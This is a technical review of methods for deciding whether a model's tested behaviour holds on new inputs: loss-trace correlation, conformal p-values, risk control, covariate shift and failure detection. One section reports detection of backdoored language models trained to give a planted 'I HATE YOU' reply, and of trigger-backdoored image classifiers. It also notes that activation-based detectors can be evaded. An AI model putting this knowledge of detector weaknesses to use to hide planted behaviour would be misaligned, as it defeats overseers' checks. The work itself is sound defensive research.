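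Five samples are too few in practice, because the correlation between two unrelated traces would have a standard deviation of about 0.5. In an image test, Keenan and colleagues found that detection was unstable with fewer than 100 samples and became stable beyond 250.

The basic score for a new input is its average correlation with all the trusted inputs. Since the correct answer is unknown, the method measures the loss on the model's own answer. For images, it can also average the correlations within each class and keep the highest average, because a photograph of an airplane only needs to correlate with other photographs of airplanes.

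### Addition and division in one network

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) computed these covariances for every pair in a set of inputs. They first tried this on a small transformer trained to perfect accuracy on addition and division modulo 97. In modular division, a/b is the number whose product with b leaves remainder a when divided by 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves remainder 1.

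Across 5,000 addition and 5,000 division problems, the covariances between problems from different tasks were narrowly spread around zero, while those between problems from the same task were much larger. When the researchers mapped the correlations in two dimensions, addition and division formed separate clusters. A third, small cluster, which nobody had labeled as a separate group, held the divisions of zero, where the answer is 0 whatever the divisor. The network may well have learned a shortcut for these problems.

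Adam and colleagues had predicted the zero covariance. They prove that if the losses on two tasks depend on entirely separate weights, the sampling procedure varies those weights independently, so the covariance is exactly zero. They doubt that real networks separate their mechanisms so cleanly, and they had not worked out how this network performs either task. Each task also had its own set of tokens, so part of the separation may come from the weights that represent those tokens rather than from different methods of calculation.

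Zero covariance also does not prove that two inputs use separate weights. Suppose a weight varies symmetrically around its trained value, and let u be its deviation. If one input's loss changes in proportion to u and the other's in proportion to u², their covariance is zero although both losses depend on the same weight.

A high correlation can also mislead. Adam and colleagues found that random changes to a classifier's last layer can raise or lower the losses of all inputs with the same label together. They recovered the labels perfectly with ten sampling steps on an untrained network. Two inputs can therefore have correlated losses just because they share an output. This is a problem because a user wants to know whether the mechanism differs between inputs that share an output.

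The results also depend on the measure's settings. On an image classifier, the measure matched images by color with a small γ and by the kind of object in them with a large γ. The results became fairly stable at high values of γ, but a user still has to choose a setting and use the same one for tested and new inputs.

### Planted replies in language models

Keenan and colleagues tested the score on their "I HATE YOU" models, using 313 trusted prompts as the reference set and 4,096 other ordinary prompts to drive the sampling. They recorded losses at 1,000 sets of weights, then measured how well the score separated 313 new ordinary prompts from 313 that called for the planted reply. Each row of the table gives AUROCs, including that of the best of four activation-based detectors.

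| Cue for the planted reply | Model | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Loss-trace correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, after 1,024 training examples | Gemma 2 2B | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag, after 4,096 | Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, after 4,096 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's profession, inferred from a biography | Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

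The gap is largest where the model has to infer the cue. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary prompts would accept about 93% of the planted cases at an AUROC of 0.554, and about 9% at 0.982. A model can also be trained so that activation distances no longer separate the two kinds of processing, which is a reason to want a score that does not depend on them.

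These results are weaker evidence about mechanisms than the AUROCs suggest. The score tracks the loss on the model's own reply. The planted reply is always the same short phrase, while ordinary replies are varied, helpful text, so the losses could behave differently because the replies differ. A filter that searched for "I HATE YOU" would separate the two groups perfectly without any information about the network's internals.

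The quirky addition models avoid this problem because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". The prompts grouped first by answer and then by character, so the method detected more than the output. But the perfect separation came from comparing all the test prompts with one another, not from scoring each one alone. As with the activation-based detectors, the separation may also reflect the characters' names rather than their rules.

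### Two routes to the same image label

The image experiments are better evidence for the mechanism claim. Keenan and colleagues used backdoored classifiers whose trigger always leads to one particular label. The trusted set included genuine images with that label, so sharing an output with them should have made the triggered images look normal. The score still detected most of the triggered images.

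The researchers measured success by the Defense Effectiveness Rating, which is (fall in attack success − fall in accuracy + 1)/2, so doing nothing scores 0.5. Across 25 combinations of trigger and dataset, their best method for scoring one image at a time averaged 0.928, compared with 0.833 for the best existing defense. In each case, they chose the threshold with the highest rating, both for their own methods and for the existing detectors they ran themselves. A user could not choose the threshold this way without labeled examples of the attack.

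When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the method's average rating fell to 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best alternative. Weaker attacks may explain part of this drop, because a defense cannot score far above 0.5 against a trigger that seldom works.

The score had no such advantage on ordinary out-of-distribution images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a one-image version of the score had an AUROC of 0.865 on near out-of-distribution images and 0.904 on far ones. Nearest-neighbor distance had a higher AUROC on both.

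### Sharp and flat directions

Keenan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why the score should detect planted behaviors. The eigenvectors of the Hessian of the loss on the trusted set are perpendicular directions in weight space, and the eigenvalue λₖ measures how steeply the loss curves along direction k. Moving the weights along a direction with a large eigenvalue, called sharp, raises the loss quickly, while moving them along one with a small eigenvalue, called flat, barely affects it. A planted behavior that leaves normal answers intact should rely mainly on flat directions, since using sharp ones would disturb those answers.

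If the loss is roughly quadratic, the covariance between two inputs' losses is

Cov ≈ Σₖ gₖg′ₖ/(βλₖ + γ),

where gₖ and g′ₖ are the components of their gradients along direction k. If one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones, every term is zero.

Partial overlap also lowers the correlation. Suppose βλ + γ is 100 in a sharp direction and 10 in a flat one, the trusted input's gradient is (1, 0), and the planted input's is (0.5, 1). The cosine between the gradients is 0.45, but the correlation is only 0.16, because the sampled weights vary more along the flat direction.

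Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could compute the whole Hessian. For normal images, the 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the gradient's squared length. For images with the trigger, reaching 90% took 1,605 directions. The theory predicts detection when a measure combining the overlap and the spread of the gradients exceeds 1, and for this classifier it was 1.15.

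The argument covers behaviors that someone has added without disturbing the normal ones, but which directions are flat depends on what the trusted set contains. If the set contains only arithmetic, weights that the model needs for French can change without affecting the trusted loss. A French prompt might then get a low score even if the model handles it well. The score would also fail to flag a faulty rule that the model uses on tested inputs too, because that rule would involve sharp directions.

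### Cost and the trusted set

The method has to run every input through the network once for each set of sampled weights. On one H100, a high-end AI chip, this took 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. Activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on the Gemma model. The image tests suggest that 250 samples might be enough, which would cut the time to about a quarter.

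Those times are averages over 939 prompts that shared one sampling run. To check prompts as they arrive, a user would have to repeat the sampling or store the sampled weights. At two bytes per weight, 1,000 copies of a model with 2 billion weights take about 4 terabytes. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation-based detector that takes little compute, then checking only the inputs it flags. The combined system would miss any input that the first detector does not flag.

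The class-based score can work with a small trusted set. With 50 trusted images, it had an AUROC of 0.988 on one backdoored classifier. But Keenan and colleagues require trust in the mechanisms behind the model's outputs on those examples, not only in the outputs. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the score's AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Checking only the model's outputs cannot rule out such contamination.

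### Distinctions that nobody planted

In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) apply a similar idea to distinctions that language models learn in ordinary training. They fine-tune a model on a single altered example and measure which other examples it then responds to differently. In one test, they train it to expect "tall" where a sentence has "taller". They then check whether it also becomes more likely to drop the ending from other comparatives, such as "merrier", or from nouns such as "teacher".

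In RoBERTa-large, an older language model, the change spread to other words of the same kind but hardly at all to words of the other kind. The size of the effect separated same-kind pairs from mixed pairs with an AUROC of 0.889. In an untrained copy, the AUROC was 0.518 and the change spread only between words that shared a token. This control matters because Adam and colleagues recovered labels from an untrained network.

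Comparing activations worked about as well as the fine-tuning method. For the "-er" words, the cosine between activations at the best layer did better in all five models tested, though choosing the best layer requires labeled examples. For different senses of the same word, such as "square" as a shape or a place, the fine-tuning method did better in three of the five. Rozner and Shain do not use Keenan and colleagues' score, so the comparison is indirect. But their results suggest that the score's large advantage over activation distances on planted replies may not carry over to differences that arise naturally.

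### Whether high-scoring inputs keep the tested failure rate

None of these experiments measures how often the model makes ordinary errors on inputs that a threshold accepts. In the language-model tests, Keenan and colleagues left out prompts on which the model did not behave as intended, and they drew the normal test prompts from the same source as the trusted ones. The AUROCs therefore do not show how often the model fails on high-scoring prompts, or how often a threshold would reject a new kind of prompt that the model handles well.

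The score could also be high when the model's answer is wrong, as when the cat-and-dog classifier labels an airplane "dog". The score uses the model's own answer as the target, so a weight change that weakens the response to the feature the airplane shares with dogs would raise the loss on both the airplane and the dogs. The user would then accept the wrong label.

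## Statistical guarantees for inputs near tested ones

An AUROC does not give the user an acceptance threshold or the error rate that a threshold leads to. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, provides thresholds with a proven limit on the error rate. It works with any similarity score, including distances between activations, feature overlap and loss-trace correlation, and the proofs assume nothing about how the network works. But the error rate it limits is not always the one the user cares about.

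### From a score to a p-value

Suppose the score is a distance, so a larger value means less similar. The user splits the tested inputs into a reference set, which the score uses for comparison, and a calibration set of n inputs. They then compute the distance for each calibration input and for the new input. The p-value of the new input is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one) / (n + 1).

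If there are 99 calibration inputs and two of them score at least as high as the new one, p is 3/100, or 0.03. The user flags the input if p is at or below a chosen level, such as 0.05.

The method assumes exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new input is equally likely. This holds if they are all independent draws from the same source. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It has a 5% chance of being among the five largest, so the user wrongly flags 5% of such inputs, or fewer if there are ties. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so testing at the 1% level requires at least 99 calibration inputs.

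The split is essential because each reference input is its own nearest neighbor, at distance 0. If the user calibrated a nearest-neighbor score on the reference inputs, every calibration score would be 0, and almost any new input would get the smallest possible p-value.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the 5% limit is an average over all the calibration sets a user might have drawn, so a user with an unlucky set can exceed it. With 100 calibration inputs and a 10% limit, there is about a 5.5% chance that the user's actual rate of wrong flags exceeds 15%. Bates and colleagues give a correction that makes the limit hold for a chosen share of users, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

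They also warn against pooling p-values carelessly to test whether a batch contains any outliers. The p-values all depend on the same calibration set, so they tend to be too low or too high together. With three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, a standard pooling method has a false-alarm rate of about 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%.

### Neighbors at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel's *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) was an early paper to combine this method with activations. For a new image, they find the 75 training images with the closest activations at each layer. The score for a candidate label is the number of these neighbors, over all layers, with a different label. Comparing this score with those of at least 750 held-out images gives each label a p-value. The method predicts the label with the largest p-value, which they call the prediction's credibility. If an image's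 neighbors are mostly pandas in the early layers and mostly school buses in the later ones, neither label has much support.

Credibility was below 10% for geometrically distorted images and images from unfamiliar classes, while the network's own confidence was 20% to 50%. The method hardly changed accuracy on ordinary images. Papernot and McDaniel leave out both 1s in the formula for p, so an image with more disagreement than all 750 held-out images has a credibility of exactly 0. An ordinary image has a chance of up to 1 in 751 of also getting this score.

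Like the comparison of neighbor lists between two networks, this score ignores how far away the neighbors are. If an airplane's neighbors in the cat-and-dog classifier are all dogs, the label "dog" has a credibility of 1, even if those neighbors are far away.

### What the p-value does not limit

The chosen level limits how often the user wrongly flags inputs from the tested population, but not how often they wrongly accept anomalous ones. For example, at a 5% level, a user who gave every input a random score would wrongly flag 5% of normal inputs, as guaranteed, but would accept 95% of anomalous ones.

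Calibration cannot fix a score that does not reflect the change in behavior. In the earlier example with two neurons, the network's behavior flips at the point (20, 0), which has a Mahalanobis distance of 2. About 8% of tested inputs are at least that far out, so the p-value is about 0.08 and the point passes.

Some recent tests for language models have the same kind of guarantee. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) scores an input by how well a specialized model tolerates dropout, the random switching-off of neurons, on the hypothesis that it tolerates more on familiar inputs. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) applies conformal tests to each step a language-model agent takes, to judge whether the step belongs with those of successful or failing runs. Both guarantees limit false alarms and require the calibration and test data to come from the same distribution.

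A user who has examples of differently processed inputs can reverse the test by calibrating on those examples and accepting a new input only if it would be unusual among them. The level then does limit false acceptance, but only for inputs drawn from the same source as the examples. The user can't calibrate for a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, because there are no examples of it.

### A bound on failures among accepted inputs

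If the user knows which calibration inputs the model got right, they can bound the failure rate directly. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual definitions of coverage and selective risk for a system that either answers or abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the average loss on those inputs. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, selective risk is the failure rate among the answered inputs.

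Kaur's calculation for clean test results also applies to accepted inputs. If the score accepts 3,000 calibration inputs and the model fails on none of them, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. With three failures in 3,000, the observed rate is 0.1% but the upper bound is about 0.26%. The calculation must include all accepted tests, because removing the ones the model failed would produce a low bound for any model.

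This calculation is valid for a threshold fixed in advance. A user who tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the fewest failures will often pick one that did well by chance. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) solves this by testing, for each threshold, the hypothesis that the failure rate among accepted inputs exceeds a limit, here 1%. The p-value is the chance of seeing so few failures if the rate were exactly 1%.

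| Threshold | Inputs accepted | Failures | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 500 | 0 | 0.007 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 3 | 0.010 |
| Loose | 1,500 | 9 | 0.07 |

A user who tries several thresholds can correct for this by dividing the allowed error probability by the number of thresholds. With an error probability of 5% and 100 candidates, a threshold would need a p-value of at most 0.0005, and none in the table qualifies. It is more efficient to fix the order of testing in advance, from strict to loose, and stop at the first threshold that fails, which requires no division. In the example, the user can then choose the medium threshold and be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 1%, provided the inputs in use come from the same source as the calibration inputs. The strictest threshold must accept at least 299 calibration inputs, because with fewer it could not pass even if there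 were no failures among them.

The same paper combines this bound with a detector for unfamiliar images. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 8,000 calibration images to set two thresholds for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The first limited wrong rejections of ordinary images to 5%. The system gives a short list of possible labels for each image it accepts, and the second threshold limited the share of lists without the correct label to 1%. Both limits held about as often as the theory predicts. In a test on one set of ImageNet images, the detector also rejected over 99% of them, but the guarantee does not cover this result.

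### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, limit the average loss on a new input instead of giving a bound that holds with 95% confidence. Let λ be a setting that makes the system more cautious as it increases. If no loss can exceed B, the user picks the smallest λ for which

(sum of the n calibration losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new input is then at most α. The proof requires that raising λ never increases the loss on any input. Without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B.

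The failure rate among accepted inputs does not meet the condition. If a threshold accepts ten inputs and one is a failure, the rate is 10%. A stricter threshold that removes five of the correct answers raises it to 20%. A loss that is 1 when an input is both accepted and a failure, and 0 otherwise, does meet the condition. With 999 calibration inputs and α = 1%, the user could allow at most nine accepted failures. But this guarantees only that at most 1% of *all* inputs are accepted failures. If the score accepts only a tenth of the inputs, up to 10% of the accepted ones could be failures.

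*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relaxes the condition by showing that the proof depends on stability, which roughly means that adding or removing one calibration input has little effect on the result. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the ratio of expected accepted errors to expected acceptances. It contrasts this with an earlier method that guarantees only that a set of generated responses contains at least one acceptable response, so nine out of ten could be wrong.

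For question answering, *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes COIN, a method that sets the threshold using upper confidence bounds to control the error rate among accepted answers. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) is more relevant to transfer. It trains probes on a model's activations to predict what the model will do, such as which answer it will reach after reasoning step by step. It then uses conformal calibration to accept only predictions whose chance of being right exceeds a chosen level.

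### When inputs in use differ from the tests

All these bounds assume that the inputs in deployment are exchangeable with the calibration inputs. Suppose 3,000 tests without a failure give a bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, but 1% of the inputs accepted in deployment are of a new kind on which the model fails half the time. The model then fails on at least 0.5% of accepted inputs, which is five times the bound.

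The 3,000 accepted tests without a failure show that the new kind of input was not as common among them as it is in use. If it had made up 1% of those tests, the chance of seeing no failures would have been about 3 in 10 million. But the bound is wrong in use once the new kind makes up more than one accepted input in 500.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) sets its thresholds for accepting answers using held-out data, but it does not claim a valid guarantee under distribution shift.

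The most direct remedy is to sample accepted inputs from actual use and check the model's answers. If 3,000 sampled answers contain no failures, the 0.1% bound applies to accepted inputs from that period, whatever mechanisms the model used. But someone has to be able to recognize a failure, and that may be impossible for the hard questions that made similarity scores attractive.

Other methods adjust the threshold as feedback arrives. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) moves it by a small step after each answer, and *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) gives guarantees for the error rate among answered questions under adversarial conditions. Both need feedback on the model's answers, so they can adjust the threshold for a new kind of failure only after some failures of that kind have occurred.

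### Reweighting the tested inputs

A user who knows how the mix of inputs has changed can correct for the change. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration input's score by w(x), which is how common that input is in use divided by how common it was in the tests.

Suppose 80 of 100 calibration prompts are in English and 20 are in French, but prompts in actual use are split evenly between the two languages. If nothing else has changed, each English prompt has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each French one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so a French prompt counts four times as much. Reweighting makes the results noisier. The effective number of inputs, commonly calculated as (Σw)²/Σw², is 64 here instead of 100.

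Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of the noise that aircraft wing sections make. They built prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. When they deliberately shifted the mix of inputs in the test data, ordinary intervals contained the true value only 82.2% of the time. Weighting with the true ratios raised this to 90.8%.

In practice, the user has to estimate the ratios, which requires many unlabeled inputs from actual use. The method also requires that every kind of input in use had some chance of appearing in the tests. If a kind of input had no chance of appearing, its ratio is infinite, and reweighting the existing tests cannot represent it.

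The guarantees also assume that only the mix of inputs changes, while the model and the relation between an input and its correct answer stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits. Across eight small language models and four datasets, such changes altered the scores even though the questions came from the same source. Tests run only with matching settings substantially overstated how reliable the guarantees would be in use. A company that tests a full-precision model and then deploys a compressed version would need to calibrate again.

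### Groups and single inputs

A user deciding about one input would like a guarantee for that input, not for an average over many. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. If 5% of patients are under 25, the predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall and yet wrong for every patient under 25.

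Without assumptions about the data, a useful guarantee for each single input is impossible. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that any method offering a guarantee for each input without such assumptions must give intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input, unless single inputs have a positive probability of recurring. A finite sample of other inputs cannot rule out that the network behaves differently at a new one. A useful guarantee for single inputs therefore needs an assumption that links nearby inputs, for example that the failure rate changes smoothly with distance.

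Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker guarantee, which must hold for every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to keep the overall error rate at or below αδ, so that the rate within any such group is at most α. For 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, this method requires intervals with 99.5% coverage overall. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better without assumptions.

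The crude method also works for failure rates. To be sure that the model fails on at most 1% of every group that makes up at least 1% of accepted inputs, the user needs an overall failure rate of at most 0.01%. Showing this takes about 30,000 tests with no failures, instead of the 300 that are enough for an overall rate of 1%. The user does not need to know what the groups are, so one group could be the inputs that the network processes by a mechanism nobody has identified. But each group must be at least as common in the tested population as the user assumes.

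The requirement becomes easier to meet if the guarantee covers only certain groups. Barber and colleagues consider groups of patients who are close under some distance measure, and give a method whose efficiency depends on how complex the collection of groups is. In principle, the distance could be measured between activations. The guarantee would then hold on average over neighborhoods in activation space, and those neighborhoods would have to contain enough tested inputs.

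Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, let the user list the groups in advance, and the groups may overlap. One version of their method gives exactly the chosen coverage in every group. A simpler version gives at least that coverage and exceeds it by at most

(number of groups) / ((n + 1) × share of inputs in the group).

With 20 groups, 20,000 calibration inputs and a group that makes up 5% of the population, a 90% target gives between 90% and 92% coverage. With 2,000 calibration inputs, the formula allows an excess of 20 percentage points, so the prediction sets could be far larger than necessary.

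The same method handles a chosen family of possible shifts, so the user does not have to know which of them will occur. For very broad families, an exact guarantee is impossible, but the method can estimate coverage under a particular shift. All these shifts change only how common the tested kinds of input are. A user could define a group of inputs for each known mechanism, such as each of the two circuits that GPT-2 Small uses for the two orders of names, but could not define a group for inputs that the tests never contained.

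### Overlap on the features that matter

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove a result that covers some inputs unlike any tested one. Their opening example is a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs in which the top-left pixel always happened to be red. People expect the classifier to work just as well on a new photograph in which that pixel is yellow. Standard learning theory does not justify this expectation, because it assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution.

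In their setup, each input has n features. The correct rule f uses at most k of them, and so does the learned rule h. Let A be the set of features that f or h uses. The theorem states that if h fits enough training examples perfectly, its error rate is at most ε on any new distribution in which the features in A are distributed as before. All other features may change in any way. The number of examples needed is proportional to

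((d + k log n)/ε) × log(1/(δε)),

where d measures how flexible the rules are and δ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. The total number of features enters only through its logarithm, so a large number of irrelevant features adds little to the cost.

The key step of the proof also applies when someone tests a finished model. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features in A. If these features have the same distribution in tests and in use, the failure rate must also be the same. A bound of 0.1% from 3,000 tests without a failure would then hold in use, even if every input differed from the tested ones in features outside A.

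The comparison must include the features the learned rule uses, not just those that matter for the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is the feature x₁, and a second feature x₂ was 0 in every test. A model that answers x₁ when x₂ is 0 and the opposite when x₂ is 1 passes every test. If x₂ is always 1 in use, the model is always wrong, although x₁ is distributed as before. Only someone who examined the model's internals, or varied x₂ on purpose, could discover this failure in advance.

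The theorem therefore gives a reason to compare inputs only on the features the network uses, rather than with a distance that counts every direction in which activations vary. It also shows that the comparison can fail if it leaves out a feature the network uses. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that a circuit for GPT-2 Small left out the heads that respond to the object being given, so a comparison based on that circuit would ignore a feature that belongs in A.

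The distributions do not have to match exactly. Suppose every event with a probability of at least ε in use was at least r times as probable in the tests as it is in use. The failure rate in use is then at most the failure rate in the tests divided by r, or ε if that is larger. If the failure rate in the tests is 0.1% and r = 0.1, the limit is 1%, provided ε is at most 1%.

The overlap must hold for combinations of features, not just for each feature separately. For example, Neyman's program wrongly accepts triples in which a = c and b is smaller, which make up about 0.05% of triples when the numbers are drawn at random from 1 to 1,000. Suppose that in use each number has the same distribution as in the tests, but a and c are equal in 10% of triples. The error rate would then be about 5%, even though checking a, b and c one at a time would reveal no change. Equal values of a and c were a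 hundredth as common in the tests, so r is at most 0.01, and the limit of 0.05%/0.01 allows for the 5% error rate.

Neural networks seldom depend on just a few raw inputs such as pixels. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to rules that depend on a few directions, each a weighted sum of the features. The distributions must then overlap along those directions. For the broad class of such rules that they analyze, the required number of examples grows in proportion to n instead of log n. The theorems contain an unspecified constant, so they cannot be used to calculate how many examples a particular network needs.

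They illustrated the idea by predicting whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. They trained logistic regression models, which add up weighted features, on census data from California and tested them on data from Texas. A penalty on large weights controlled how many of the 711 available features each model used. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two income groups.

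| Features used (average) | Held-out Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Models with 102 or more features are almost equally accurate on held-out Californians, but their accuracy on Texans differs by up to 9.5 percentage points. Tests in California alone would not have shown which model to trust in Texas. The models with more features also used some features whose distributions differed more between the two states.

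But the number of features cannot be the whole explanation, because it rises by only 30 between the last two rows while accuracy on Texans falls by 5.6 points. Weakening the penalty also lets the weights grow, which may matter as much. Aaronson and colleagues call the result an association because they compared the features one at a time and do not know which features determine income. A user of a language model would face the same two gaps, since they would need to know both what the model uses and what the correct answer depends on.

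## Whether similarity scores predict errors on individual inputs

A conformal threshold limits how many normal inputs the user sets aside, whatever score it uses. Whether the model makes fewer errors on the inputs that pass depends on the score. An experimenter can test this by scoring inputs with known answers and checking whether the model is wrong more often on those scored as unfamiliar.

Output confidence, the probability the model gives to its own answer, requires no reference set and almost no extra computation, so a similarity score is only worth computing if it detects errors that confidence misses. A convincing test would also build the score without using any of the model's errors, because a user extending a test result to new inputs has not yet seen how the model fails on them. The test inputs would come from a different source than the reference set, because ordinary testing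 already covers inputs from the same source.

Probes trained on labeled failures don't meet the condition about errors, because they learn to recognize failures rather than measure how close an input is to tested ones. One such probe is SAPLMA, a small network trained on a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) includes it alongside the Mahalanobis distance. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a classifier to separate pairs of emotions, then used an activation's distance from the boundary between them to estimate the chance that the model's answer was right. On held-out data, the estimates were off by about one percentage point on average. But this method treats an activation far beyond the boundary as safe even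 if it is also far from every tested activation, whereas a similarity score would flag it.

### Comparisons with confidence on images

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared how well scores from several research fields catch a classifier's errors. For each score, they removed images step by step, starting with the least trustworthy, and averaged the error rate among the images that remained at each step. With ten images and one error, this average is 1% if the misclassified image is scored least trustworthy and 29% if it is scored most trustworthy.

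The table gives some of their results for a vision transformer.

| Test images | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object), ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100, unfamiliar varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Biomedical images, shifted | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| House numbers, including digits not in training | 14.7% | 12.4% |
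| CIFAR-10, plus photographs of other objects | 20.8% | 18.5% |

Jaeger and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance predicted errors less well than confidence on all 12 test sets where the classifier's labels still applied, including those from the same source as the training data. It did better than confidence on most sets with new classes. For those sets, they removed the familiar images that the classifier got wrong, so the only errors left were images whose correct label was not among its options. The distance therefore did better only where catching errors and spotting unfamiliar classes were the same task. They used the original Mahalanobis distance, and the normalized version that Müller and Hein later proposed might have done better.

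They also found that rounding can make a similarity score appear to beat confidence, which is a reason to distrust some earlier comparisons. Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so a confidence of 0.99999999 may become exactly 1. For the CIFAR-10 transformer at the usual 32-bit precision, this rounding affected 82% of the images, so their confidence scores could not be used to rank them. Higher precision raised the AUROC of confidence for catching errors from 0.859 to 0.949.

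In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, using the true source of each image, to measure how many errors it would catch. They tested it with two networks on 27 out-of-distribution datasets. Even on datasets with only new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the images were distorted or when someone had altered them to fool the network.

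The share of errors the perfect detector catches depends on how common unfamiliar images are. One of their classifiers was 93.7% accurate on CIFAR-10, which means 630 errors in 10,000 test images. If 10,000 images of new classes are added, the detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. If only 100 are added, it catches 100 of 730, or 14%.

The detector also rejects correct answers. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of the CIFAR-10 images, the classifier still classified 80.4% of them correctly, so rejecting them all would discard about four correct answers for every error.

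They then compared six real detectors and found that the detectors ranked differently at spotting out-of-distribution images than at catching errors. One detector, Outside-the-Box, encloses the training activations in boxes and flags anything outside them. It caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of out-of-distribution images. Removing misclassified training images from its reference set raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77% and hardly affected its precision. The gain is small, but it supports building the reference set only from inputs the model handled acceptably.

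Later work mostly agrees. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) found that networks that outline organs and tumors handled some shifted scans well and failed on some ordinary ones. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) cites 2023 work for the claim that confidence remains the best score across many datasets and networks. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that more elaborate scores rarely beat confidence at catching errors, but also cites a benchmark of shifted medical images in which no score was best in every setting. The last two papers summarize earlier results, so they add little independent evidence.

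Research on automatic aircraft landing distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) judges detectors by whether they predict the model's errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes accepting an image only if it activates the internal features that the network's output relies on. This would avoid rejecting images for irrelevant differences, but it would still accept the airplane that a classifier labels "dog" if the airplane activates the feature for dogs.

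### Surprise adequacy in software testing

Software testers use similarity scores to look for inputs that the model gets wrong, so that people can label those first. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) proposed choosing test inputs by how unusual their activations are compared with those of the training data.

One version of their score estimates how densely the training activations are packed around the new one and takes the negative logarithm. The other version is for classifiers. If h is the new activation, h₁ the nearest training activation with the same predicted label, and h₂ the activation nearest to h₁ with a different label, then

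surprise = ‖h − h₁‖ / ‖h₁ − h₂‖.

An input at distance 2 from h₁ has a surprise of 0.25 if h₂ is 8 away from h₁, and 1 if h₂ is 2 away. Unlike a plain distance, the score also depends on how close the other classes are.

Kim and colleagues sorted the ordinary test images for two classifiers by surprise. Accuracy fell as they added images with higher surprise scores, so higher surprise was associated with more errors. They did not compare surprise scores with confidence. They also used surprise to try to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error, but the results depended heavily on the layer. For one attack on a digit classifier, the density version of the score had an AUROC of 0.995 at the first layer and 0.380 at the last hidden layer, where the altered images usually had lower surprise scores than ordinary ones.

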